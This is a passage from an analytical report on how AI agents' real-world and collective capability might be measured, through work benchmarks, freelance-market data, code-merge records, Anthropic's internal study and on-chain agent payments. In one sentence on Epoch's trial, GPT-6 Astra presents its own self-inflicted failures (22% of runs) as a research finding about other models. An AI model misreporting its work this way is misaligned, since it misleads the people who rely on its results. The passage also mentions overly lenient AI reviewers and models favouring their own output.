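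| Who judges | people, against a professional's work | people, against a professional's work | an AI model, against a checklist |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

These scores are too old to describe today's models, but they show how much the choice of tasks matters. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of GDPval tasks at its highest effort setting, but completed 2.5% of RLI projects at medium effort. Models were strong at producing documents, which GDPval tasks mostly require, but weak at producing the images, sound and 3D objects that RLI projects mostly require. Neither figure measures the share of digital work that the model could do.

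Each benchmark also has its own problems. About 5% of GDPval tasks ask for something like a forecast of a period that is now over, so an agent with web access can look up what happened. Mercor's task writers used AI models to help make their tasks harder, and it is unclear whether those tasks still resemble ordinary work. All the APEX-Agents tasks are public, so future models could learn them in training, whereas the RLI keeps 230 of its projects private.

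### Would a perfect score mean automation?

The Center for AI Safety argues that the RLI trend "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing". Brand and Burnham think the tasks in all three benchmarks are too self-contained to support such a conclusion. Employees usually have to find out what a manager wants, ask colleagues for missing information and revise the work after feedback. They also have to know their company's policies and strategy, which the test materials leave out.

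They expect AI systems with very high scores to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. The criticism applies less to the RLI than to GDPval, because freelancers often work from a brief with little other context. But freelancers also talk to their clients, and the RLI excludes projects that require this.

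Epoch AI has tried to supply some of the missing context by testing agents on its own work. In February 2026, its *How close is AI to taking my job* argued for choosing tasks that people do regularly and periodically checking how well AI does them. In that first attempt, the tasks came from one researcher's job, and the agents failed all of them.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a larger trial. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model got roughly the context a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the points on checklists of what Epoch expects from its staff. Hong and colleagues stress that all of this work would have needed revision or been rejected.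 In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, and it presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the tasks and grading were the same as in October, the Fable models gained 17 points in a month but still produced no work that Epoch would have accepted from an employee. Models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to be cautious about critics and automated judges.

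The trial is small, and one organisation both set and graded the tasks. Epoch's staff can recognise good work of this kind, but other employers may be less demanding. Hong found, for instance, that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. The scores are also poorly suited to tracking progress over time, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began completing it most of the time, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. The average score on the remaining tasks could therefore stay flat while AI took over more of the work. Epoch would do better to keep the old tasks in the average or publish a list of the tasks it has handed over to AI.

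### Timeliness, noise and coverage

The RLI could be much timelier. At launch, one evaluation took about 11 minutes, so having three evaluators each grade all 240 projects would have taken about 137 hours in total. Even at Fable 5's cap, running the model would cost no more than $36,000. An AI company or a government could easily afford both. Evaluations will take longer as agents' mistakes become harder to spot, and evaluators need training, but the long gaps between results seem to reflect priorities more than cost. Outside testers also need access to the models, as the interruption to the Fable 5 evaluation showed, and they can't test models that developers keep internal.

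The RLI's main strength is that its projects stay the same. In usage data, the success rate changes when people start to delegate harder jobs, but a rise on the RLI has to come from the agents, their working conditions or the grading. To check for changes in conditions and grading, the team could run one older model under every new set of conditions and have evaluators regrade some old deliverables without knowing their age. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page currently gives the benchmark a review verdict of "Not enough info", and publishing these checks would help to change that.

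The RLI's coverage is narrow, but it complements the usage data because Claude's traffic is heaviest in software and the RLI is strongest in design, video, audio and architecture. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology. A sudden advance in one of those fields might not affect RLI scores at all.

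Teamwork is the most important exclusion for measuring collective capability. One freelancer could do any RLI project alone, so a good enough single agent could in principle complete them all. A network of agents that could do the work of an architecture firm, dealing with clients, engineers and planning officials over several months, could score no higher than that agent.

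## What do freelance markets, code repositories and workplaces show?

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on old freelance projects. Most of those projects came from a market that is still operating, so if clients now give such jobs to AI, they should be posting fewer of them there. Software teams and employers also keep useful records. A code repository stores every change that a team has accepted, and a company can count the contracts it processed or the sales it closed. These records are more realistic than a test because the people behind them had money or working software at stake. But nobody created them to measure AI, and many things besides AI affect them.

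### Jobs that clients stop posting

Freelance markets should react to AI sooner than ordinary employment does, because a client can switch to AI by not posting the next job, without laying anyone off. For this reason, Reshef and Hui chose Upwork freelancers for their study of the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. "There is little friction in this marketplace," Hui explained in WashU Olin's *Study: AI tools cause a decline in freelance work and income* (2023).

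Freelance job postings have fallen sharply. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, cites the data company Vollna's analysis of more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 categories, including writing (32%), IT and networking (27%) and translation (20%). In the first half of 2026, the whole market shrank by another 19.1% and entry-level jobs by 29.3%. Upwork's managers told investors early in 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

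AI is probably responsible for some of this, but a 19% fall across the whole market could have many other causes, such as clients running short of money, hiring employees or moving to another platform. Comparing entry-level jobs with the whole market removes anything that affected all jobs equally, and leaves a relative fall of about 13% (0.707 / 0.809 ≈ 0.87). However, a downturn among small businesses might reduce entry-level jobs the most even without AI.

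Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA made a more careful comparison. As SmarterArticles (2026), in *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity*, describes, they followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They scored each job category for its exposure to language models, using the ratings by Eloundou and her co-authors. Translation scored highest, while photography and audio production were near the bottom. They then compared how the categories changed after ChatGPT's release:

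estimated effect = change in exposed categories − change in less exposed categories

If translation jobs fell by 20% and photography jobs by 13%, for example, the estimated effect would be a fall of seven percentage points. A recession that reduced both equally would not affect the estimate.

Demand in the exposed categories fell by about 7%. Siddiq and Zhang focused more on how clients choose between freelancers, so they measured how well profile information predicted who got hired. The table gives their results for the most exposed categories.

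| Measure | Average change since ChatGPT's release | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive power of skills, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Advantage of having a strong profile | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Contracts won by cheaper freelancers | +3.2% | +7.9% |

Clients seem to find freelancers more interchangeable than before. The UCLA Anderson Review suggests that AI has narrowed the gap between highly skilled workers and less experienced workers who use AI. Another possible explanation is that freelancers now write their profiles with AI, so clients learn less from a polished profile. But credentials and client ratings, which are harder to improve with a chatbot, lost about as much predictive power as self-presentation did.

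These results are limited as evidence of AI capability mainly because they don't show who did the work. If a cheap freelancer with ChatGPT now satisfies clients who used to hire an expert, that shows what the freelancer and ChatGPT can do together. Clients also choose cheaper freelancers when they have less money, and comparing exposed with less exposed categories removes this effect only if budgets tightened equally in both. The effects might have grown recently because models improved, or because clients and freelancers gradually learned to use AI.

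### Jobs that AI creates

AI also creates freelance work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (November 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, compares data on ChatGPT use with Upwork job postings. AI-related postings have spread to a wider range of activities and shifted towards work such as building AI into applications and producing AI-generated video.

MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that AI-related postings had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same subcategory and month, but offered hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts for AI-related work also involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. At a 1.5% higher rate, 41% more hours would cost about 43% more, so the larger budgets seem mainly to pay for more work. However, these figures come from different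 samples of contracts and show associations, not effects of AI.

This makes the falling counts harder to interpret. A client who once posted separate jobs for a script, illustrations, editing and a voice-over might now post one large job for an AI-generated video. Postings would fall from four to one even if the client spent the same amount on freelancers. Counts can also overstate growth in spending. According to 虎嗅网's article, the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while their average value fell by 13%, so their total value rose by about 65% (1.9 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65).

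Some of the new work exists because people have to supervise, review and correct what AI produces. Earlier Upwork research, cited in the joint study, found growing demand for services that include these tasks. A jump in capability could reduce this work by making corrections unnecessary, or increase it by persuading more clients to try AI, so an observer can't be sure whether the number of AI-related jobs would rise or fall.

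*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* also can't show whether people who use ChatGPT for a task would otherwise have hired someone, because its two datasets are not matched. Upwork could investigate this by asking clients who have stopped posting a certain kind of job how they get it done now, and whether they use a chatbot or a group of agents, since an unposted job leaves no record of what replaced it.

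### Accepted code as evidence

Software teams keep more detailed records. A programmer or an agent proposes a change to the code by opening a pull request. A reviewer may ask for revisions, and if they approve the change, the team merges it into the shared code.

The number of pull requests that agents open is poor evidence of capability, because an agent can produce a thousand bad ones with little effort. Merges are better evidence, because maintainers have to maintain the code they accept and so have good reason to reject bad changes. However, a merge does not prove that the code was useful, and the share of pull requests that a team merges depends on how difficult the changes were.

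Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. It is harder to identify which individual contributions came from agents. Some agents open pull requests from their own accounts or add a line crediting themselves, but a programmer can remove the line or submit the agent's code from their own account. Counts of labelled pull requests therefore miss some of the agents' work, and a change in labelling habits can look like a change in activity.

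Studies can avoid this problem by comparing programmers or companies before and after they adopt agents, without labelling each change. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) did this for tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, which introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted for all four months of the study. Engineers mostly started using the agents because people they knew did. The amount of merged code could therefore keep growing as more engineers in a company adopt the agents, even if the agents stay the same.

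Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed records of 300 million work events at 718 companies, including code changes, calendar entries and issues (the tasks and bugs a team tracks). Companies adopted AI at different times, which let Chen and Stratton compare those that had adopted it with those that hadn't yet. Agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to finished software. Code reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

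Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, reports that lines of code rose by about 30%, but resolved issues did not increase significantly. Reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although the pull requests were no larger. This suggests that the drafts were worse, but companies may also have tightened their approval rules after outages.

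The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Microsoft's engineers may have split their work into smaller pull requests, or its review process may have handled the extra code better. Either way, the apparent effect depends heavily on the measure. Someone counting lines of code at the 718 companies would have seen a large effect, while someone counting resolved issues might have concluded there was none.

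### When agents also review the code

A shortage of reviewers can hide an improvement in coding agents, and ending the shortage can look like a sudden improvement. Suppose a team's only reviewer can check 50 pull requests a week and approves 80% of them, so the team merges 40. Agents then double the number of pull requests to 100 a week. The team still merges 40, and 50 wait for review. If an AI reviewer then checks all 100 and also approves 80%, merges double to 80, although the coding agents have not improved since the week before.

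This would be a gain in *collective* capability if the AI reviews code as well as the human reviewer did, because a group of agents could then write and check software without a person. If the AI approves bad code, the group has only lowered the standard. The number of merges would be the same in both cases.

AI reviewers may well be too lenient. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge accepted far more work than human evaluators did. Code is easier to check automatically than a bathroom design because a reviewer can run tests, but tests cover only the faults someone anticipated.

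InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the Claude Code team's code and that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Fifty rounds could mean that the review was very thorough or that the agents kept making new mistakes. In one case, a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The number of review comments is therefore an unreliable measure of how much correction an agent's work needs.

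Human reviewers may be changing as well. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agent activity began. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the shift to wider changes in software development. Some of those 228 developers may have used AI without leaving a trace, which would weaken the comparison. Whatever the cause, a rising acceptance rate could reflect more permissive reviews as much as better code.

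A better test is whether accepted code lasts. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) applied this test to Anthropic's code in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, they compared agent-written code with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Over the following 90 days, engineers deleted or reverted the two kinds of code at similar rates. This is reassuring, but engineers may have given agents the easier changes, and bad code can survive because nobody has read it.

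### Inside Anthropic

The same study reports that AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked in August 2026. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1. The figure counts only sessions that employees started themselves, and it leaves out agents that run without anyone directing them:

ratio = total working time of agents / (number of employees × 40 hours a week)

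Anthropic has about 3,500 employees, so a ratio of six would mean 840,000 agent hours a week, equivalent to 5,000 agents running around the clock. The calculation includes each subagent's time, so four subagents that each pursue a wrong idea for an hour add four hours. The ratio measures activity, and it would rise just as much if the agents became slower.

Output per person at Anthropic has also risen. By mid-2026, engineers were committing (saving to the codebase) about five times as many changes per person as in December 2025. Salespeople closed more deals and lawyers processed more contracts. But the company tripled in size within a year while its revenue grew rapidly, and a salesperson can close more deals just because more customers want the product.

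Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had started using coding agents with 74 who had not. They measured how each engineer's output changed over time and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose substantially after engineers adopted the agents. The comparison rules out company-wide growth as the explanation, but engineers chose when to adopt, and some may have done so just as they began a project that required a lot of code.

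The State of AI describes an earlier Anthropic report, which found that the amount of code the company's typical engineer merged each day had grown eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When it polled 130 research staff, their median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Even this lower figure is based on the staff's own judgment, and people sometimes misjudge how much time a tool has saved them.

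### Human attention as the bottleneck

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic. If better scheduling reduced this to 60%, agents would work for 40% of each session instead of 20%, which would double the hours of agent work in the same sessions without any improvement in the model.

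Employees also can't read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the study's estimates of reading time at 250 words a minute. A week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 43 hours in finance and accounting, and 424 hours in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Most of this text is probably not worth reading, but the estimate makes it clear that people are approving work they have only partly checked.

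Hochstein, a software engineer, also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, and an employee who ignores five unimportant requests in order to work on one serious problem may be making the right choice. One engineer complained that agents make trivial requests sound as urgent as serious ones.

Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as writing instructions for groups of agents, building dashboards to monitor them and setting one agent to review another. Its share of employees' Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%. This may be the study's most relevant figure for collective capability, because it shows that people still do much of the coordination. If meta-work fell while the amount of finished, lasting work kept growing, that would suggest the agents had begun to coordinate themselves.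 But meta-work could also fall because employees had finished building their tools, so an observer would have to check who was assigning and reviewing the work.

### Is a frontier company a leading indicator?

Wilmers and colleagues argue that Anthropic, as a company at the frontier of AI adoption, "could be a leading indicator" of how AI will change work elsewhere. One reason to agree is that Anthropic lacks many of the obstacles that keep other companies from using what AI can already do. Its staff understand the models, and it has reorganised its work around them. A new capability should therefore have visible effects there sooner than at a hospital or a bank.

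At one company, teams that used Claude heavily began to realise in January 2026 that they could leave more of their coding and debugging to it, and a new model strengthened this impression. Performance engineers, who make software run faster, benefited so much that, according to one employee, the company changed what it looked for in new hires "basically overnight". By April, engineering and research teams had made junior technical hiring a lower priority. The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026.

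Anthropic is an unusual company, though. It makes software, its employees are experts in Claude, and one of them described an "eternal pressure" to use it for everything. What works there may never work at a company whose records are on paper or whose mistakes can injure people. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes, of earlier Anthropic research, that the company benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary. Outsiders can't reproduce the new study because Anthropic released only aggregated figures.

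Self-interest doesn't explain everything Anthropic publishes. The company qualified its own eightfold figure, and its economist Peter McCrory wrote in July that he had so far seen no significant impact on the US labour market, as Fortune (2026) reports. These admissions make its researchers more credible, but the company is still atypical.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. That resembles what happened at Anthropic. However, because all the companies are Anthropic's customers, the sample is unlikely to include those that tried AI and gave up. The interviews also can't establish how much of the reduced hiring was due to AI.

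Economists trust building permits as a leading indicator because they have seen construction follow permits many times. There is no such record of the rest of the economy following an AI company, so nobody knows how long the delay would be or how likely the same changes are to happen at all. A fair test would be to write down now which changes at Anthropic should appear elsewhere, in which industries and by when. A rise in the share of finished work that nobody had to correct would be a better change to predict than a fall in junior hiring, which has many other causes.

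A weaker argument is enough to detect capability. At most, Anthropic leads in *adopting* AI, and its records, like any record of effects, are at best a coincident indicator of capability. Such an indicator would still be very useful, because if a group of agents at Anthropic completed a job that no single agent could, the capability would exist whether or not any other company ever used it.

### Timeliness, noise and coverage

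Merges in public code repositories are the fastest of these signals because anyone can see them within minutes. The freelance studies took months to appear. Siddiq and Zhang's data ended in March 2026 and their paper came out in June, while the data on prices and hours in the OpenAI and Upwork study ended in April and came out in November. Anthropic's August figures became public after two months, but the change its teams noticed in January became public only after nine. An agreement to report unexpected changes like that one promptly would shorten the delay more than faster statistics would.

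The freelance data are also the noisiest. In a market that can shrink by 19% in half a year for unclear reasons, an observer could easily miss an effect of 7%, so they need comparison groups, which require many months of data. Code data are less affected by the business cycle but more affected by changes in working habits. A team can double its merges by splitting each change in two or by letting an agent approve changes. Checking whether the code lasts would remove some of this noise, but it would take another 90 days.

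Each source has narrow coverage. Upwork is a single marketplace for remote work, and public repositories exclude most of the code that companies write. The workplace evidence comes from one AI developer and some of its customers. Unlike the other sources, however, a company's internal records can connect a job to all the agents that worked on it, the people who helped and the result.

Anthropic may start to publish more data of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. They could then check whether a single agent could have done the jobs that groups of agents finished, which isn't possible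 with public data.

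## What do payments made by agents reveal?

When agents belong to different owners, one may have to pay another for its help. In the earlier financial report example, suppose that agent B, which finds documents, belonged to a data company that charged two cents a search. Agent A would pay it, and the payment might appear on a public ledger. AI providers' logs can't link work across companies, so payments could reveal collaborations that those logs miss. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) predicts that a vast economy of agents will form spontaneously in this way, closely connected to the human one. So far, most of the public data come from a single payment scheme, x402, and much of its traffic is payments from wallets to themselves or to other wallets in the same group.

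### How an agent pays for something

x402 takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a code that web engineers set aside in 1997 for paid content and that almost nobody used. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced the scheme in May 2025. A purchase has four steps:

1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a company filing.
2. The server replies with the code 402, a price, an address to pay and the currency it accepts. This is nearly always USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.
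3. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation for the payment. A company called a facilitator checks it, records the transfer on a blockchain (a public ledger) and pays the ledger's fee, known as gas.
4. The server delivers the filing.

The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, and no person approves the purchase. Someone only has to fund the agent's wallet beforehand.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis from the blockchain company TRM Labs, compares x402 with three other schemes. Google's AP2 lets a merchant verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase, which the law firm Fenwick says existing payment systems are not well suited to do. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy from merchants inside a conversation with an AI assistant. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, is like x402 in that it is for software buying from software.

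Cards work well when an agent books a flight for someone, but the fixed card fee would be more than the price of a two-cent search. Banks and merchants hold the records of card payments, so outsiders mostly study x402, the only one of the four schemes whose full volume is visible on public ledgers.

### Merchants, agents and scripts

An x402 payment may come from an agent buying data from an ordinary business, or from an agent hiring another agent for part of a job. It may also come from a script (a simple program with no AI) that buys a weather report every hour. Only a payment between two agents would be direct evidence of agents working together, but the ledger records all of these as a transfer from one address to another. Hodge points out that a script and an agent leave identical records. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) adds that x402 payments look the same on the ledger as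 other authorised USDC transfers, because the exchange between buyer and server happens off the ledger.

Some marketplaces exist for agents to hire one another. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a little-known tracker, counts 413,569 such jobs on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase incubated, and about $1.0 million settled between agents in total. But it can match only 584 (1.5%) of the 39,843 paying addresses it has recorded to a named agent.

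### Three totals for the same month

In early 2026, Bloomberg reported that agents had made $24 million of payments in 30 days, based on data from x402.org, the payment scheme's own website. For the same period, the data company Allium recorded about $3 million. Lucas Shin, an analyst at Artemis, another data company, then removed wash trades, which are transactions that a party makes with itself or an accomplice to inflate activity. According to Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, that left $1.6 million.

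Wash trading explains only $1.4 million of the $22.4 million gap between the highest and lowest totals. The remaining $21 million must come from differences in what the sources counted, which Levine doesn't explain. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such differences can be by applying several counting rules to the same 280 days on Base, from September 2025 to June 2026.

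| What counts as an x402 payment | Total value |
|---|---|
| Any USDC transfer sent by an address that has ever relayed an authorised payment | $42.3 billion |
| Any transfer with the type of authorisation that x402 uses | $772 million |
| Only those that a known x402 facilitator processed | $44.1 million |
| Only those that also went to a service in the x402 catalogue | $13.3 million |
| Only those where the payer also had no detected link to the service | $188,000 |

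The rule in the third row is the most sensible definition of an x402 payment, and Ling and colleagues use it for their main results. Under that rule, there were 136.7 million payments, but they found that most were not purchases between independent parties.

### How analysts identify artificial payments

Faking payments can be worthwhile because public rankings order services by the number of payments they receive. It is also cheap, because the facilitator pays the gas and the money can go back to its owner. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in gas, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. This contradicts GOAT Network (2026), a blockchain vendor that recommends x402's history as evidence because it "cannot be faked cheaply".

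Artemis's filter flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or pass money in circles. The company keeps the exact rules secret so that nobody can design payments to evade them, but this means outsiders cannot check the rules. Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that over 91 days from November 2025 the filter flagged an average of 64% of payments, and 90% on the worst day.

Four Pillars also examined a case that the filter had mostly let through. Thirty new wallets appeared on the Polygon blockchain on 18 January 2026. They made about 1.93 million payments of exactly one cent to the same address, at a steady rate day and night, and nearly all of the wallets stopped paying around 1 February. The address belonged to AIsa, a platform that charges agents for each piece of data they collect from sites such as X. Agents may have been collecting data on a schedule, or somebody may have been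 inflating the figures. Four Pillars concluded that the ledger alone wasn't enough to tell which.

Ling and colleagues explain why cases like this are hard to judge. Analysts of other markets treat automated trading, identical amounts and groups of wallets with one source of funds as suspicious. But real agents are automated, a service with a fixed price receives identical payments, and a company may legitimately fund a thousand agents from one account. A test that is still useful is whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's group of wallets. If a funder gives 100 wallets $50 each and the wallets pay a "service" that returns everything to the funder, nobody outside the group has earned anything. Ling and colleagues used this test to sort the payments into three categories.

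| Category | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and payee are in one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | No link between payer and payee was found | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. The largest internal group belongs to lnpay, described on its product page as the "AIsa Payment Gateway". On Base, 337 of its wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98% of the money to the original funder. This makes the innocent explanation of the Polygon payments somewhat less likely.

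The test can discard real activity, for example if a platform holds its customers' money and uses internal payments to record work that its agents really did. Ling and colleagues compare such payments to entries in a payment processor's books, and make no claim about any company's intentions. The test can also keep artificial payments if it misses the link between two wallets. They therefore give only a range for genuine purchases over the 280 days, from $188,000 to $20.3 million.

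The groups also differ in when they pay. Payers at catalogued services are mostly active for part of each day, probably because people are directing them, while wallets in the fictitious and internal groups pay at nearly the same rate around the clock. Ling and colleagues use this difference to describe the groups, not to classify payments. A filter based on timing would become less accurate as agents became more independent, because payments from an agent that worked all night without supervision would look fictitious or internal.

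### Visa's average payment

Visa published cumulative figures with Artemis that exclude identified wash trades and tests. From May 2025 to 21 April 2026, x402 processed about $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions, so the mean payment was

$15,000,000 / 109,600,000 ≈ $0.137

or about 13.7 cents. In its first few weeks, MPP settled about $25,000 in 115,000 transactions, a mean of about 22 cents. But Visa's page describes the average payment on both schemes as "a fraction of a cent", which is wrong by a factor of more than ten if "average" means the mean.

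The description may fit a typical x402 payment better. Crypto.news reports that the analytics company Chainalysis found that payments above $1 make up 95% of the value transferred through x402. If that also held for Visa's data, all the smaller payments would total about $750,000. They are the great majority of the 109.6 million payments, so they would average about 0.7 cents. However, FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports that in Chainalysis's later data, the most common payment on Base was between 1 and 10 cents. Either way, most of the value comes from a few large payments while most payments are tiny, so the total value and the number of payments can move in opposite directions.

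### How much of it comes from agents?

In September 2026, Hodge reported that most x402 volume did not come from AI agents. TRM Labs had found $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since May 2025. It removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Two tests then estimated how much of this came from agents:

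- The permissive test counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. They accounted for 7.5% of the screened value, or about $1.9 million.
- The strict test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. That left 0.6%, or about $150,000.

These tests depend on a guess about how agents behave. They count an agent that buys from one service at a fixed price as a script, as Hodge acknowledges, and a script with varied purchases as an agent. They also exclude some of the most interesting cases for collective capability. An agent that regularly hired another for $20 jobs would fail even the permissive test, and a specialised agent with only three clients would be excluded with the small sellers. Hodge's estimate reasonably describes ordinary small purchases by agents, but it is not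 an upper limit on paid collaboration.

A cumulative count of payments can't fall, so it hides declines in monthly activity. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives newer figures from Chainalysis, in which the cumulative number of x402 payments on Base rose from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to over 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Chainalysis's head of research expects further growth to be exponential. But in the monthly data from Ling and colleagues, November and December 2025 account for 107 million of the 136.7 million payments, and the monthly count fell from 64 million in November to about 12 million in January.

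*What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026), from the smaller tracker x402intel, could tie only $32,900 of payments on Base to catalogued sellers in the 30 days to 12 October. It also cites another source's total of $1.24 million for facilitators. Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026) reported in August that volume without wash trades had passed its earlier peak, with most of the growth on Polygon. Four Pillars found the 30 wallets on Polygon too, so the result depends heavily on the filter used to remove wash trades.

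Nearly everyone who publishes these figures has a financial interest in the subject. Coinbase created x402 and runs the facilitator that processes 64% of the payments on Base. Allium and Artemis sell blockchain data, and Levine bought the data for his article from Allium through x402. Visa, which paid for the Artemis research, runs a card network and contributed to MPP. TRM Labs and Chainalysis sell tools for tracing and monitoring cryptocurrency payments, and Hodge concludes that agents' purchases will need new compliance controls. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, an investment firm that would benefit if x402 looked popular, which makes his low figure more credible. Ling and colleagues work at universities and describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat it, so their results deserve the most weight.

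### What volume can show about capability

Even a perfectly filtered total would record only what agents bought. According to FintecDaily, the largest category on Base is access to AI models, followed by data and search. Levine's examples include browser sessions, generated images and web pages from Firecrawl at one cent a query. That query costs one cent whether the agent uses it for a trivial answer or an important discovery. Like token volume, spending can fall as agents improve, because a better agent may need fewer searches to produce the same report.

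Payments also depend on who owns the agents. If one firm owns all four agents in the financial report example, A can delegate to the others without paying. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as working together efficiently when they can call one another like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs. Inside one company, such calls use computing power but involve no purchase. If A's owner bought the company that owned B, payments between the two would stop even though the agents did the same work.

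Some features of the payments, such as the variety of services an agent buys for a single job, would be more informative than their volume. An agent that buys company filings, court records, translations and computing time within an hour may be assembling something complex. But intermediaries can hide this variety. Hodge found that many payments for AI services in mid-2026 went through a single payment router, so the ledger would show one payee however many services the agent used.

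Chains of subcontracting would be closer to what the patchwork AGI hypothesis predicts. If agent A pays agent B for a market analysis, and B pays agent C to extract the figures, B is both a worker and a manager. Ling and colleagues looked for such chains on Base and found almost none. The payments formed separate stars, each with many wallets paying one central address, and most pairs of large recipients shared no payers. This is fairly good evidence that agents were not widely hiring one another through x402 on Base before late June 2026. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because B might receive money at one address and pay C from another, or pay by card.

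Repeat purchases are harder to interpret. A buyer who returns was probably satisfied, and Grigera Naón reports that about 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. However, about half of the payers in ASPERN's data paid once and never returned, and 446 addresses made 87% of the payments. In the data from Ling and colleagues, wallets in the fictitious group were the most persistent. They were typically active for 220 days, compared with 16 days for payers at catalogued services. An observer would learn more from an agent that tried several sellers and kept returning to the one whose work was best, but identifying such an agent requires data on quality.

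Escrow could provide some of that data. A third party holds the buyer's money until the buyer accepts the work, so releasing it is evidence that the job was completed. ASPERN counts 17,831 escrows between agents on the Cardano blockchain since June 2025. If the contracts also recorded what each job was and which agents worked on it, researchers could give the same job to a single agent and compare the results. Colluding parties could still approve each other's work, so someone independent would need to check it.

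### Agents trading in a controlled market

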